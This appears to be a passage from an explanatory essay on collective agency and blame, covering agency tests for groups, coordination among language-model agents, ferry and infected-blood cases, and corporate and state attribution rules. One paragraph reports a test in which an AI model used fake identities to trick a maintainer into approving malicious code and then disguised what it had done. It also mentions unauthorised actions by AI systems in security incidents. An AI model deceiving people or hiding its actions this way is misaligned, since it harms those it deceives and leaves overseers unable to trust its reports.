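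The second country pollutes more, even though nobody has taxed it, because each extra unit of pollution does less harm when the total is lower. A forecaster who assumed that the second country's emissions would stay at 2 would expect the first country to emit about 1.33 and the total to fall to about 3.33. A forecaster who treats both countries as agents can predict the second country's response, which separate forecasts would miss.

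We can also estimate *D*/*B* for the second country from its response. Its pollution rose by 0.25 while the total fell by 0.5, so it pollutes half a unit more for each unit the total falls. Jørgensen and colleagues estimate *D*/*B* in the same way, by changing preferences in the other countries and observing how a country with unchanged preferences responds.

### Five countries and three voting rules

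In the full simulation, 1,000 citizens are divided among five countries, with 99 in the smallest and 412 in the largest. Each citizen's utility function has the same form as a country's, with randomly drawn weights. Each country uses a voting rule to turn its citizens' preferences into a level of pollution. The interventions lower the benefit that individual citizens get from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

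Jørgensen and colleagues tried three rules:

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG):** Citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Payments between citizens make honest reporting each citizen's best choice.
- **Median vote:** Each citizen votes for a level, given what other countries emit, and the country adopts the median vote.
- **Random dictator:** The country picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen prefers.

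For each rule, Jørgensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium among all the citizens and tried to reproduce it with a model of only five agents, one per country. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to translate changes in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into a value of *A*/*B* for each country, then tested it on 500 other sets. The baseline forecast was that the interventions would change nothing. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

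| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result confirms what follows from the algebra. A sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so a VCG country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect estimates.

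The median vote has no such guarantee, which makes the 88.6% more interesting. A likely explanation is that the median voter's utility also has the assumed form, though a different citizen may become the median voter when preferences change.

Under the random dictator, each decision is rational for the citizen who makes it, but the next decision may serve a different citizen's preferences. Moen's group under a permanent dictator, by contrast, is as predictable as the dictator. The single-agent model did worse than the baseline even though Jørgensen and colleagues gave it average values of *D*/*B* computed from the citizens' preferences. But the baseline error is also large, since any single forecast will often miss a random outcome. A model that predicted the probabilities of different outcomes might do better, but the simulation did not test one.

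### How much the agency assumption contributes

These percentages may overstate how well the single-agent model works. The neural network takes the changes to every citizen's preferences as input and can set every country's *A*/*B* accordingly. With *D*/*B* fixed, for any given pollution levels there is a set of *A*/*B* values that produces them. In the two-country example, a modeller could reproduce emissions of 3 and 1 by setting *A*/*B* to 10 and 6.

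The predictions of a neural network that had only learned to predict pollution could therefore look like the choices of five rational countries. Such a network would do well under any rule that reliably turns preferences into pollution and badly under a random rule, which is the pattern in the table. The algebra independently shows that the countries are agents under VCG, but for the median vote the simulation shows only that the outcome is predictable, not whether treating countries as agents helps to predict it.

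A stricter test would let each country's *A*/*B* depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to derive the other countries' responses from their goals, as in the hand calculation, where only the first country's *A*/*B* changed. Comparing the result with a neural network that predicts pollution directly would also help, because a forecast of no change is easy to beat.

The simulation is also far from any real country. Its citizens are equations whose utilities have the same form as the one the test assumes for countries. The interventions are small, lowering a benefit weight of between 0.35 and 0.65 by at most 0.1. Everyone is in equilibrium, so the model does not describe agents that are still learning or that cycle without settling. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simplicity over realism to illustrate the theory.

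Applying the test to a real organisation would be harder. Jørgensen and colleagues describe their approach as "black-box" because it doesn't require members to have particular thoughts about each other. But checking the abstraction condition requires either a reliable model of the members or the ability to intervene on the group and observe the result. A regulator can't raise a fine 1,000 times to see how a company responds. Interviews and minutes may be the best substitute, which supports the case in *Explaining Collective Agency* for looking inside the organisation.

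Passing the test does not settle whether a group is responsible for its actions, because the test omits List's further condition that an agent can judge what it owes to others. Other causal accounts of agency do aim to explain responsibility, including the one that *Agency as difference-making* (Himmelreich, 2015) develops for groups and AI systems.

### Measuring coordination among language models

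Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents as a future application but do not test any. Riedl (2025) ran experiments on such agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a different test. He asked whether a group as a whole carries information that its members do not carry separately.

Information about an outcome can come from several sources in different ways. Two thermometers in the same room give redundant information, because either would do. A source has unique information if no other source provides it. Synergistic information is available only from the sources together. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells an observer whether the tosses match, but both together settle it. For two sources, the total information divides into four parts:

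total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

With the coins, the total is one bit (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). Each coin alone provides zero bits, so the whole bit is synergistic. In most cases the division is less clear, because the equations do not fix all four parts. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that no definition is best for every purpose. Researchers also choose which parts, outcome and timescale to analyse.

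Riedl's agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see each other's guesses, and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

The agents usually lose this game if they all guess the same number. Suppose the target is 123. If all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, and if they all guess 13, it is 130. To win, some agents have to guess differently from others, for example seven guessing 12 and three guessing 13.

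Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only a description of the game and advice to search by halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One of his measures, the "practical criterion", compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

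score = information from the group's error − sum of the information from each member's guess

A positive score means that the group's error predicts more than the sum of what the members' guesses predict separately. After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of groups had scores that were significant individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, so an overseer could not use this measure to tell whether a particular group is coordinated.

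On a second measure, about 32% of groups showed synergy between pairs of agents. It was least common in the groups told to think about others (18%, against 37% with the basic instructions). Riedl then repeated the analysis with a finer division of the guesses and subtracted what agents would do if they halved the range without coordinating. Now only the groups told to think about others showed synergy, whereas with a simpler correction for trends over time, they were the only groups that did not. Riedl attributes the reversal to sparse data, which is plausible, but the verdict on a group then depends heavily on the comparison used. Riedl and Rosas describe the results as corroborated by robustness tests, which seems to overstate the support for them.

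Riedl found the clearest difference in how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing under the first two sets of instructions, but they clearly predicted the error under the third, which had agents think about each other. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. GPT-4.1 groups were about equally successful under all three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which suggests that groups benefit when members share a goal but play different roles.

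Riedl tried four other models. Groups of agents running the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won between 5.5% and 14% of games, depending on the instructions, while groups running the other three won between 51% and 75%. Qwen3 agents often got stuck repeating the same reasoning when the feedback seemed to contradict their own search, because they could not tell whether the others had changed their guesses. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

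Riedl's test and the abstraction test can disagree about the same group. If ten identical copies pursue one goal in lockstep, a model of one rational agent may predict them perfectly, so they could pass the abstraction test of Jørgensen and colleagues. But if the group's error gives one bit of information about the next error, each copy's guess gives the same bit, and Riedl's practical criterion yields 1 − 10 = −9. A group can also have synergy without any goal. Riedl notes that such patterns arise in simple systems, including the spread of contagion, and warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from them. A regulator who wants to know how a group will respond to a penalty needs the abstraction test, because Riedl's measures do not identify what the group is trying to achieve.

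Other researchers are developing tools for narrower questions. *CAMO* (2026) searches simulations of language-model agents for the smallest set of causes that explains a group outcome, partly by changing something and rerunning the simulation. It shares the emphasis on interventions but explains the group through its members. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for coalitions in the systems' internal representations and proposes using the method to flag cases for closer inspection. Its language-model experiment compared positions in the text a single model was processing, so it has not yet shown that the method finds coalitions among separate language-model agents.

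*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) uses disturbances to test whether a group's agreement is genuine or arises because the models flatter each other or started out alike. It also measures how far an agent moves its stated opinion towards a neighbour's. Across 15 models, those that moved more in pairs tended to move less in groups, though the correlation of −0.48 could be chance (p = 0.07). Only measurements taken in groups predicted group behaviour, so an evaluator who tests agents two at a time may learn little about how ten of them will behave together.

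## When blame belongs to the group as well as its members

Knowing how a group will respond to a fine does not tell us whom to blame when the group causes a disaster. On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with her bow doors open. Water rushed in, and the ship listed to port and sank (Douglas, *Master or Servant*). The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193.

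An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had terrible safety procedures. List quotes a description of the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged seven people and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven, including the captain. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun, and the judge told the jury to acquit them.

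Philosophers call this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap. On Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which List adapts, a gap arises when three things are true:

- A "merely minimal agent" does something. Such an agent can act but cannot bear responsibility for what it does.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- If a normal human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

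The word "fully" is List's addition, and it allows for partial gaps, in which some people are to blame but not for enough.

The third clause fits the ferry case best. Someone who owned and sailed a ferry alone, and was as careless about safety as this company, would be to blame for the deaths. It is less certain that the second clause fits. The acquittals show that prosecutors could not prove manslaughter, but the captain, the managers and the directors may still have borne a good deal of moral blame.

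The first clause assumes that the company could not bear responsibility, which is the point in dispute. List says that the law did not treat the company as something that could be responsible, but this is not quite right. Douglas reports that the court accepted that a company could be convicted of manslaughter. A commentator whom List quotes gives a better explanation, that the law required prosecutors to find a liable individual first. The case is therefore clearer evidence of a gap in the law than of a gap in morality.

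Even a real responsibility gap would not prove that the company was to blame. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, where people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. It would be absurd to blame "the pedestrians" as a group just because nobody else can be blamed. People who find such gaps intolerable could instead judge individuals more strictly. To blame the company itself, they would have to show that a company can deserve blame.

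### Three conditions for being fit to be blamed

List and Pettit's conditions for this come from an earlier article by Pettit. As Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, summarises them, the agent must meet all three:

- **A morally significant choice:** it is an autonomous agent that may have to choose between doing good and doing harm.
- **Judgment:** it has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options.
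- **Control:** it has the control needed to choose between them.

In later versions, List makes access to information a separate condition, which reasonable access satisfies. A careless agent, such as a ferry company that never asks whether its doors are shut, therefore can't plead ignorance if it could easily have found out.

**Firms** clearly face morally significant choices. Courtenage's example is a chemicals company that can dump its waste in a river or pay more to dispose of it safely. As evidence that firms can make moral judgments, List points to compliance departments and ethics committees. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom Courtenage quotes, argues that a company's structure embodies consistent commitments about facts and values that reliably guide what it does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a compliance department shows that a company can produce moral judgments,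 but those judgments don't guide anything if management always overrules the department. List calls it an empirical question whether a given company meets the conditions, and we can't answer it from an organisation chart.

List argues that a company has control over what it does only if it has alternatives and its own beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. A board that considered a safer course and rejected it would meet both requirements.

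States are harder to assess. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. The public inquiry's final report, published in May 2024, found that the state had also covered up what happened. Storrs-Fox describes the widespread view that the state and the health service are themselves culpable.

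The inquiry is good evidence that a state can judge its own conduct, but it came decades after the decisions, when other people held the relevant offices. To blame the state for those decisions, we need to know that it could have made such a judgment at the time and acted on it. Licensing, procurement and risk assessment were separate tasks, and what one office knew may not have reached another. If the state could not combine what its offices knew, it had less control than the phrase "the British state knew" implies.

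Current AI agents face choices that matter morally. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code to reach its goal. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

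The model hid what it had done, which suggests it could predict that people would object. It could do this without judging that deception is wrong. Language models discuss ethics fluently, but that doesn't show whether moral judgments guide what they do. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, describe this as the majority view about the systems that existed then, which were much less capable than today's.

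There is also little evidence about control, though AI systems are easier to study than companies in this respect. An evaluator can run an AI agent many times from the same starting point and may find that it sometimes behaves better. But models usually generate text partly at random, so this variation may not reflect any judgment about what to do.

List proposes that regulators license powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. A ferry company that fell short could not run ferries. For AI systems, he would accept legal representatives who take on the responsibility instead. The proposal gives companies a reason to set up ethics committees, but regulators would have to check whether those committees ever block a decision.

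### What the people involved answer for

Blaming a group still leaves the question of what its members answer for. List holds that people share responsibility for what a group or an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly and willingly play certain roles:

| Role | In a group | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | managers, officials, representatives | operators |
| Authorising | directors, owners, shareholders, regulators | owners, providers, regulators |
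| Designing | founders, policy makers, institutional designers | creators, manufacturers, software designers, policy makers |

The ferry's captain and officers enacted the company's decision to sail. The directors authorised how the company ran its ships, and whoever wrote or failed to write the safety procedures had a design role. A cook on board also contributed to the voyage, but nobody would blame the cook for the open doors.

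List argues that the members' shares of blame need not add up to the blame we would place on one person who did the same thing. The size of the shortfall depends on how we count contributions. Suppose all five directors of a company vote to cut its safety checks. If any one of them had voted no, the motion would still have passed four to one. If each director is responsible only for the difference their own vote made, none of them is responsible for the cut.

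List rejects that way of counting. He suggests that a contribution counts if it is a necessary part of some set of contributions that is enough to produce the result. Any three yes votes are enough to pass the motion, and without any one of them the other two would not be. So every director shares the responsibility, and this gap disappears.

Premise voting produces a responsibility gap that is harder to close. It led the release committee to launch a model that B and C both wanted to hold back. If responsibility requires support for the outcome, B and C are not responsible for the launch. In List's example of the three judges, none of them supports the verdict, so none would be responsible for it.

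But B and C knew the charter. If B thinks a model is unsafe and casts a vote that helps release it, we can fairly ask why B didn't at least raise the alarm. The case for a gap is stronger when members can't foresee how their answers will combine, as may happen when separate teams certify the tests and the safeguards.

### Groups are made of people, and AI systems are only caused by them

The three roles look alike in groups and AI systems, but people relate to the two differently. A group is partly made up of its members, so a committee cannot change its view unless a member's view or the procedure changes. The people who build an AI system cause it to be as it is but are not part of it, so it can reach a new conclusion without any change in what they think.

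List concludes that he does not need an impossibility theorem to show that an AI system is a separate agent. The theorem was useful for groups because a critic might argue that, if members' attitudes determine the group's attitudes, the group's agency is just theirs. That argument cannot be made about an AI system. List compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally held responsible for what those children do as adults.

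The comparison with parents is generous to designers, who, unlike parents, choose goals to suit a customer and sell copies. But in a 2004 article that List quotes, Andreas Matthias argued that manufacturers and operators of learning machines cannot be responsible for behaviour they are unable to predict. List disagrees that unpredictability alone excuses them. In a thesis on unforeseen harms, Porter explains why it might not, tracing responsibility to the people who decided to delegate to the system, even if they later could not control it and did not know what it was doing. For example, someone who releases an unpredictable machine into traffic has at least chosen to take that risk.

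The difference between constituting and causing also affects moral agency. A company can draw on its members' understanding of right and wrong, but an AI system has no members. It is therefore easier to show that an AI system is distinct from the people around it than to show the same of a company, but harder to show that the AI system is fit for blame.

### Whether an engineered agent can be autonomous

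Some philosophers deny that either is fit for blame. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible. They rely on Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, in which an agent's history matters as well as its present abilities. Two people might have the same values and reason equally well, though one formed her values over a lifetime and someone secretly implanted the other's last night. We would hesitate to blame the second person for acting on them. Engineers gave the robot its values, so Hakli and Mäkelä deny that it has the autonomy that blame requires.

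The argument could also apply to companies, since founders give a company its purpose much as engineers give a machine its goals. Courtenage accepts the argument for machines, comparing design to covert manipulation, but makes an exception for collectives because they choose through human members. A firm's staff can decide that the founder's aim was bad and drop it. This seems right for most companies, but it depends on members having the power to make the change. If nobody inside a company can amend its charter, the company is more like a machine whose goals were set by its engineers.

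Courtenage also allows that a machine might be free enough if its design were sufficiently abstract, but leaves open whether anyone can say how abstract that is. Language models are hard to classify because their developers don't write each response but do choose what the training rewards. If the objection succeeds against AI systems, it also gives their designers more responsibility, because we usually blame whoever implanted the values, at least for the harms they could have foreseen.

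### Whether only individuals intend

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez raises a different objection, which Fourie summarises. Velasquez argues that actions always originate in a company's members. The company shapes and carries out their intentions but has none of its own. In later work he distinguished "intrinsic" intentionality, which requires a conscious mind, from "as-if" intentionality, which we ascribe by analogy or the law declares for convenience. On this view, a company can intend to raise its prices only in the as-if sense.

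List's definition of an agent doesn't require consciousness, but Velasquez can accept it for purposes of prediction and still say that blame requires more. They disagree about whether only a conscious being can deserve blame, and evidence about how companies behave won't settle that.

Velasquez's objection is weaker in the ferry case. The company's fault was a lack of care, which requires no intention to harm, and nobody accused it of meaning to sink its ship. It is also hard to trace a missing safety procedure to a particular member. The objection is stronger against blaming companies for deliberate wrongs such as fraud, where intention is part of the charge. It is strongest against blaming AI systems, which have no conscious members who could form an intention.

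### Who pays when a group is to blame

Even if groups can deserve blame, one worry is that blaming them lets managers point to "the company" and keep their jobs. List treats a group's responsibility as separate from its members', so settling one does not settle the other. The ferry prosecutors, for example, charged both the company and seven people. A referee whom List cites suggests barring individuals guilty of bad conduct from their profession, which would penalize people whom a corporate fine does not.

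This reply shows that blaming the firm need not excuse anyone, but not that investigators who can get a large payment from a firm will still pursue its managers. Establishing that would take evidence about prosecutions, which an argument about the nature of groups can't supply.

Punishing a group can also hurt members who did nothing wrong. A fine may lead a ferry company to lay off deckhands. Compensation for infected blood comes from taxpayers, some of whom were patients. Defenders of group blame can answer that being harmed by a punishment is different from being blamed. When a court fines a parent, the children have less to live on, but nobody blames them for the offence.

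That answer works better for firms than for states. Shareholders chose to invest, can lose no more than they put in, and would have kept the profits if the company had got away with it. Most citizens never chose their state and can't easily leave it. Punishment is also only one response to wrongdoing. Storrs-Fox mentions apologies, compensation and public denunciation, and a state can apologise without burdening its citizens. List suggests restricting a company's operating permissions, but this too may harm its staff.

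### Whether gaps do any harm

Perhaps we should live with responsibility gaps. List concedes that his definition of them also covers animals. If a dog bites a child although its owner took every precaution, a minimal agent has caused harm and nobody is fully responsible, though a human attacker would have been. Few people think this calls for a new theory of responsibility. The law can make the owner pay anyway, and List suggests strict liability (liability regardless of how careful one was) for AI systems that cannot be made responsible agents. Fourie similarly observes that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it isn't a moral agent.

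List's main worry is that companies will hand risky decisions to AI systems to escape liability, and then say that "the algorithm did it". Strict liability removes much of that incentive, because the owner pays for the harm regardless of who or what made the decision. Existing law may therefore deal with the most dangerous effect of the responsibility gap.

Compensation does not give victims an admission that somebody wronged them. After the infected blood report, the prime minister and the head of the health service in England apologised on behalf of their institutions. If only individuals can do wrong, it is hard to see what the prime minister was apologising for, unless it was something he had done himself. Many victims evidently want such apologies, though critics may call them mere ceremony. On this view, a gap in responsibility does some harm even when all the victims have been compensated,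 but less than people who speak of an accountability crisis suggest.

A responsibility gap exists only when no agent could fairly bear the blame, not whenever nobody has been blamed. Fourie points out that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular agent, whether the companies or the developers who set up the tests. But the companies are obvious candidates for blame, because they built the systems and chose the test conditions.

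### Groups with human and AI members

The cases so far involve either people or machines, but a company may soon have AI agents working as engineers, inspectors and managers alongside its human staff. Storrs-Fox asks whether such a mixed group can be blamed in the same way as a human one. He assumes that current AI agents cannot understand moral matters, but argues that a mixed group may still understand them through its human members. The group is culpable for an action, however, only if it could apply this understanding to that action. Storrs-Fox concludes that, for the group to be culpable, humans must play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

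Suppose a future ferry company has one AI agent close the doors and another decide when to sail. Its human directors understand that drowning passengers is wrong, but none of them takes part in individual departures. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company might not be culpable for sailing with the doors open, although it would have been if a human officer had given the order. It could still be culpable for adopting the system, since its directors made that choice themselves.

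Storrs-Fox argues that we often can't avoid the problem by blaming the human members as a group of their own, because no such group exists. The left-handed employees of a company have no goals or plans as left-handers, and they wouldn't acquire any if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues. Similarly, the humans in a company of humans and AI agents may coordinate only through the company as a whole.

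Hakli and Mäkelä deny that a hybrid group can be a responsible agent. They also argue, against some philosophers, that robots cannot be partly responsible for what a hybrid group does if robots cannot be moral agents. Storrs-Fox can accept this second claim, because he holds the group responsible and gives its AI member no share of the responsibility. Similarly, a company isn't excused from blame for a crash just because its delivery van bears none. The dispute is about whether a group can remain a moral agent when many of the members who do its work are not moral agents.

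Philosophers have only begun to work on this. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a workshop held in Oxford by the Institute for Ethics in AI, covered the analogy between AI systems and groups and how AI members affect a group's obligations. Storrs-Fox spoke on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy. Toni Erskine, who works on moral agency in international relations, spoke on distinguishing human, institutional and "synthetic" moral agency to avoid misplaced responsibility. Hess treated organisational structure as a kind of AI technology, reversing the usual comparison.

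Storrs-Fox holds that if an AI agent acts as a member of a mixed group, its action is also the group's, and the group can answer for it. He thinks this will often be a reason to require that AI agents act only as members of such groups, with humans in the right places. How well this requirement works depends heavily on where the humans are placed. A company could satisfy a crude version of it by having one employee approve thousands of AI decisions a day, but with only a few seconds for each, the employee would have little chance of noticing a wrong one.

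## How the law attributes acts and knowledge to firms and states

Courts often have to decide what a company did and what it knew, whether or not philosophers agree that a company can know anything. They use attribution rules, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. An attribution rule turns facts about individuals, such as who approved a release and who had read the test results, into an act or state of mind of the company, much as a voting rule turns members' votes into a committee's decision. In both cases, two rules can give opposite answers about the same people.

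In an invented case, an engineer at an AI developer discovers that the company's new medical model sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose of a common drug. The engineer records the flaw in the bug tracker and plans to fix it later, believing that the release is months away. The manager of the medical division has scheduled the release for Friday and approves it that morning, unaware of the flaw. The wrong doses injure several patients.

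Suppose a statute makes it a crime to release a medical AI model while knowing that it has a dangerous flaw. At one company, an engineer knows about the flaw, but the manager who releases the model does not. Whether the company committed the crime depends on the rule for attributing its employees' acts and knowledge to it.

### Vicarious liability in the United States

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. It began as a rule about damages, but the US Supreme Court accepted it for a federal crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). A jury had convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager of paying illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The court upheld the railroad's conviction, reasoning that a company can fairly be held responsible for the acts and intent of an agent who uses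 the authority it gave them to set rates.

Federal courts now generally convict a company if any employee commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior, and the company may be convicted even if it had forbidden the act. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association for attracting conventions. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though the agent's superiors had told him not to do this.

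The rule makes an employer liable for an offence that an employee has committed in full. In the invented case, no employee committed the full offence, so the developer is not guilty of knowingly releasing a flawed model. It may still have to pay damages. If a careful engineer would have warned colleagues at once, the engineer's failure to do so was negligent, whatever the engineer believed about the release date, and the injured patients can sue the developer for it.

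### The British "directing mind" rule

British courts traditionally looked for a guilty person much higher up in the company. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and ran out of the reduced packets. An assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones, the shop manager failed to notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. The company had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care.

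The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the shop manager was "another person". Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind or hands of its own, so it must act through people. When someone who directs the company acts for it, that person's mind is the company's mind. The manager ran one shop among hundreds and took orders from the people who directed the company, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's.

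This rule works well enough for a small firm whose owner does everything. In a large firm, the directors seldom handle the operations in which offences happen, and the less they hear about those operations, the harder it is to convict the company. The rule was a major obstacle to convicting the ferry company. Our AI developer would probably escape liability too, even if the engineer had told the manager everything on Thursday, because neither the engineer nor the head of one division is likely to count as its directing mind.

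### Attribution through senior managers

Parliament relaxed the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the change took effect on 26 December 2023 and applied only to economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, removed the limit to economic crimes. Under section 250, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of the manager's authority (Reed Smith, 2026). This wider rule replaces the one in the 2023 Act and covers offences committed on or after 29 June 2026 (Withers, 2026).

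According to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation's activities should be managed, or in managing them. A senior manager need not sit on the board. The 2023 Act specified "the whole or a substantial part" of those activities. That qualification would probably still have protected Tesco, because one shop is not a substantial part of a national chain.

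Kingsley Napley (2026) call the expansion "transformative", which it may be for many prosecutions. The head of the developer's medical division is probably a senior manager. If the engineer had told her about the flaw on Thursday and she had released the model anyway, the company would be guilty along with her under the reform. But she didn't know, so she committed no offence that the court could attribute to the company. The reform increases the number of people whose guilt counts as the company's, but one of them must still be guilty.

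British law makes an exception for deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Had a patient died, prosecutors could have argued that never checking the bug tracker before a release was a gross failure of organisation, without having to find one person who knew both facts.

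### Collective knowledge

The rule that best fits the invented case comes from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer at a Boston branch cashed several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together for more, and the bank did not report them. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both.

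The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their operations into small parts and should not escape liability by dividing knowledge in the same way. But the crime also had to be wilful. To decide whether it was, the court looked for deliberate disregard of the duty to report by employees, or flagrant indifference to that duty by the bank, rather than adding up innocent states of mind.

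Under the collective-knowledge rule, the AI developer knew about the flaw through its engineer and about Friday's release through its manager, so it knowingly released a dangerous model. If the statute also required wilfulness, prosecutors would need further evidence, such as proof that managers had ignored earlier warnings about the bug tracker.

The next table gives the company's position on the charge of knowing release. In the first column, nobody has both pieces of information. In the other columns, the person named knows about the flaw and releases the model in the course of the job.

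| Rule | Nobody knows both | Junior engineer | Head of division | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability (US) | not guilty | guilty | guilty | guilty |
| Directing mind | not guilty | not guilty | probably not guilty | guilty |
| Senior manager | not guilty | not guilty | guilty | guilty |
| Collective knowledge (US) | guilty | guilty | guilty | guilty |

Pooling works better for knowledge than it would for beliefs in general. People can only know what is true, so the pooled facts cannot contradict each other. If a court instead pooled the beliefs of the release committee, whose members disagree, it would attribute to the company both the belief that its safeguards work and the belief that they do not.

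A court that pools employees' knowledge can credit a company with a conclusion that nobody there has drawn. This rule may be defensible for assigning liability but useless for predicting what the company will do. For example, a court might find that an AI developer knew it was about to release a dangerous model, even though nobody at the developer had thought so. A forecaster who accepted that the company knew this, and that it wanted to avoid lawsuits, would have expected it to postpone the release. The forecast would have been wrong, because nobody who could affect the decision had put the knowledge together.

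Not all American courts accept the rule, even for liability. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government use it to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The refusal seems right where the penalty is for deliberate dishonesty. Careless communication can kill people, but it is a different fault from going ahead despite knowing the danger. The invented company deserves a charge of negligence more than one of knowing release.

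### When an official's act is the state's

International law has a separate set of attribution rules for states. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, collected them in its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat several of them as statements of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

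In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) described the state as "a real organized entity" but added that it "cannot act of itself". An act of the state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. The attribution rules determine whose conduct counts as the state's.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state **organ** counts as an act of the state, whether the organ is a ministry, a court or a village council. Any separate legal identity a ministry has under domestic law makes no difference in international law. When Brazil restricted imports of retreaded tyres, for instance, a World Trade Organization panel held that rulings by Brazilian courts did not release Brazil from its trade obligations. Another government seeking redress can therefore treat ministers and judges as part of a single state, although a forecaster would be unwise to assume that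 they think as one.

Article 5 also covers bodies with **delegated authority**, which can be private. The commentary in the United Nations edition of the Articles gives the example of a railway company with police powers. If its officers detain a passenger under those powers, the detention is an act of the state, but ticket sales by its clerks are acts of the company alone.

Article 7 covers organs and delegated bodies that **exceed their instructions**. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. An international commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. The Spanish government defended such a rule in 1898 on the practical ground that victims could rarely prove whether an official had acted on orders. The rule has limits. When an Iran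 Air agent demanded extra money to put a passenger on a flight for which she had a confirmed ticket, a tribunal found that he had acted for himself, although the Iranian government controlled the airline.

This is close to the American rule that a company is responsible for the acts of its disobedient members. According to the commentary, a state can be responsible without intending harm, unless the particular obligation requires such an intention, as the prohibition of genocide does.

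### Effective and overall control

International law does not attribute most private conduct to the state. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them select targets. Nicaragua argued that the contras' crimes were therefore American acts, but the International Court of Justice disagreed in 1986. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but found that the contras could have committed their crimes without American control. For the crimes to count as American acts, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had **effective control** of the operations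 in which they happened.

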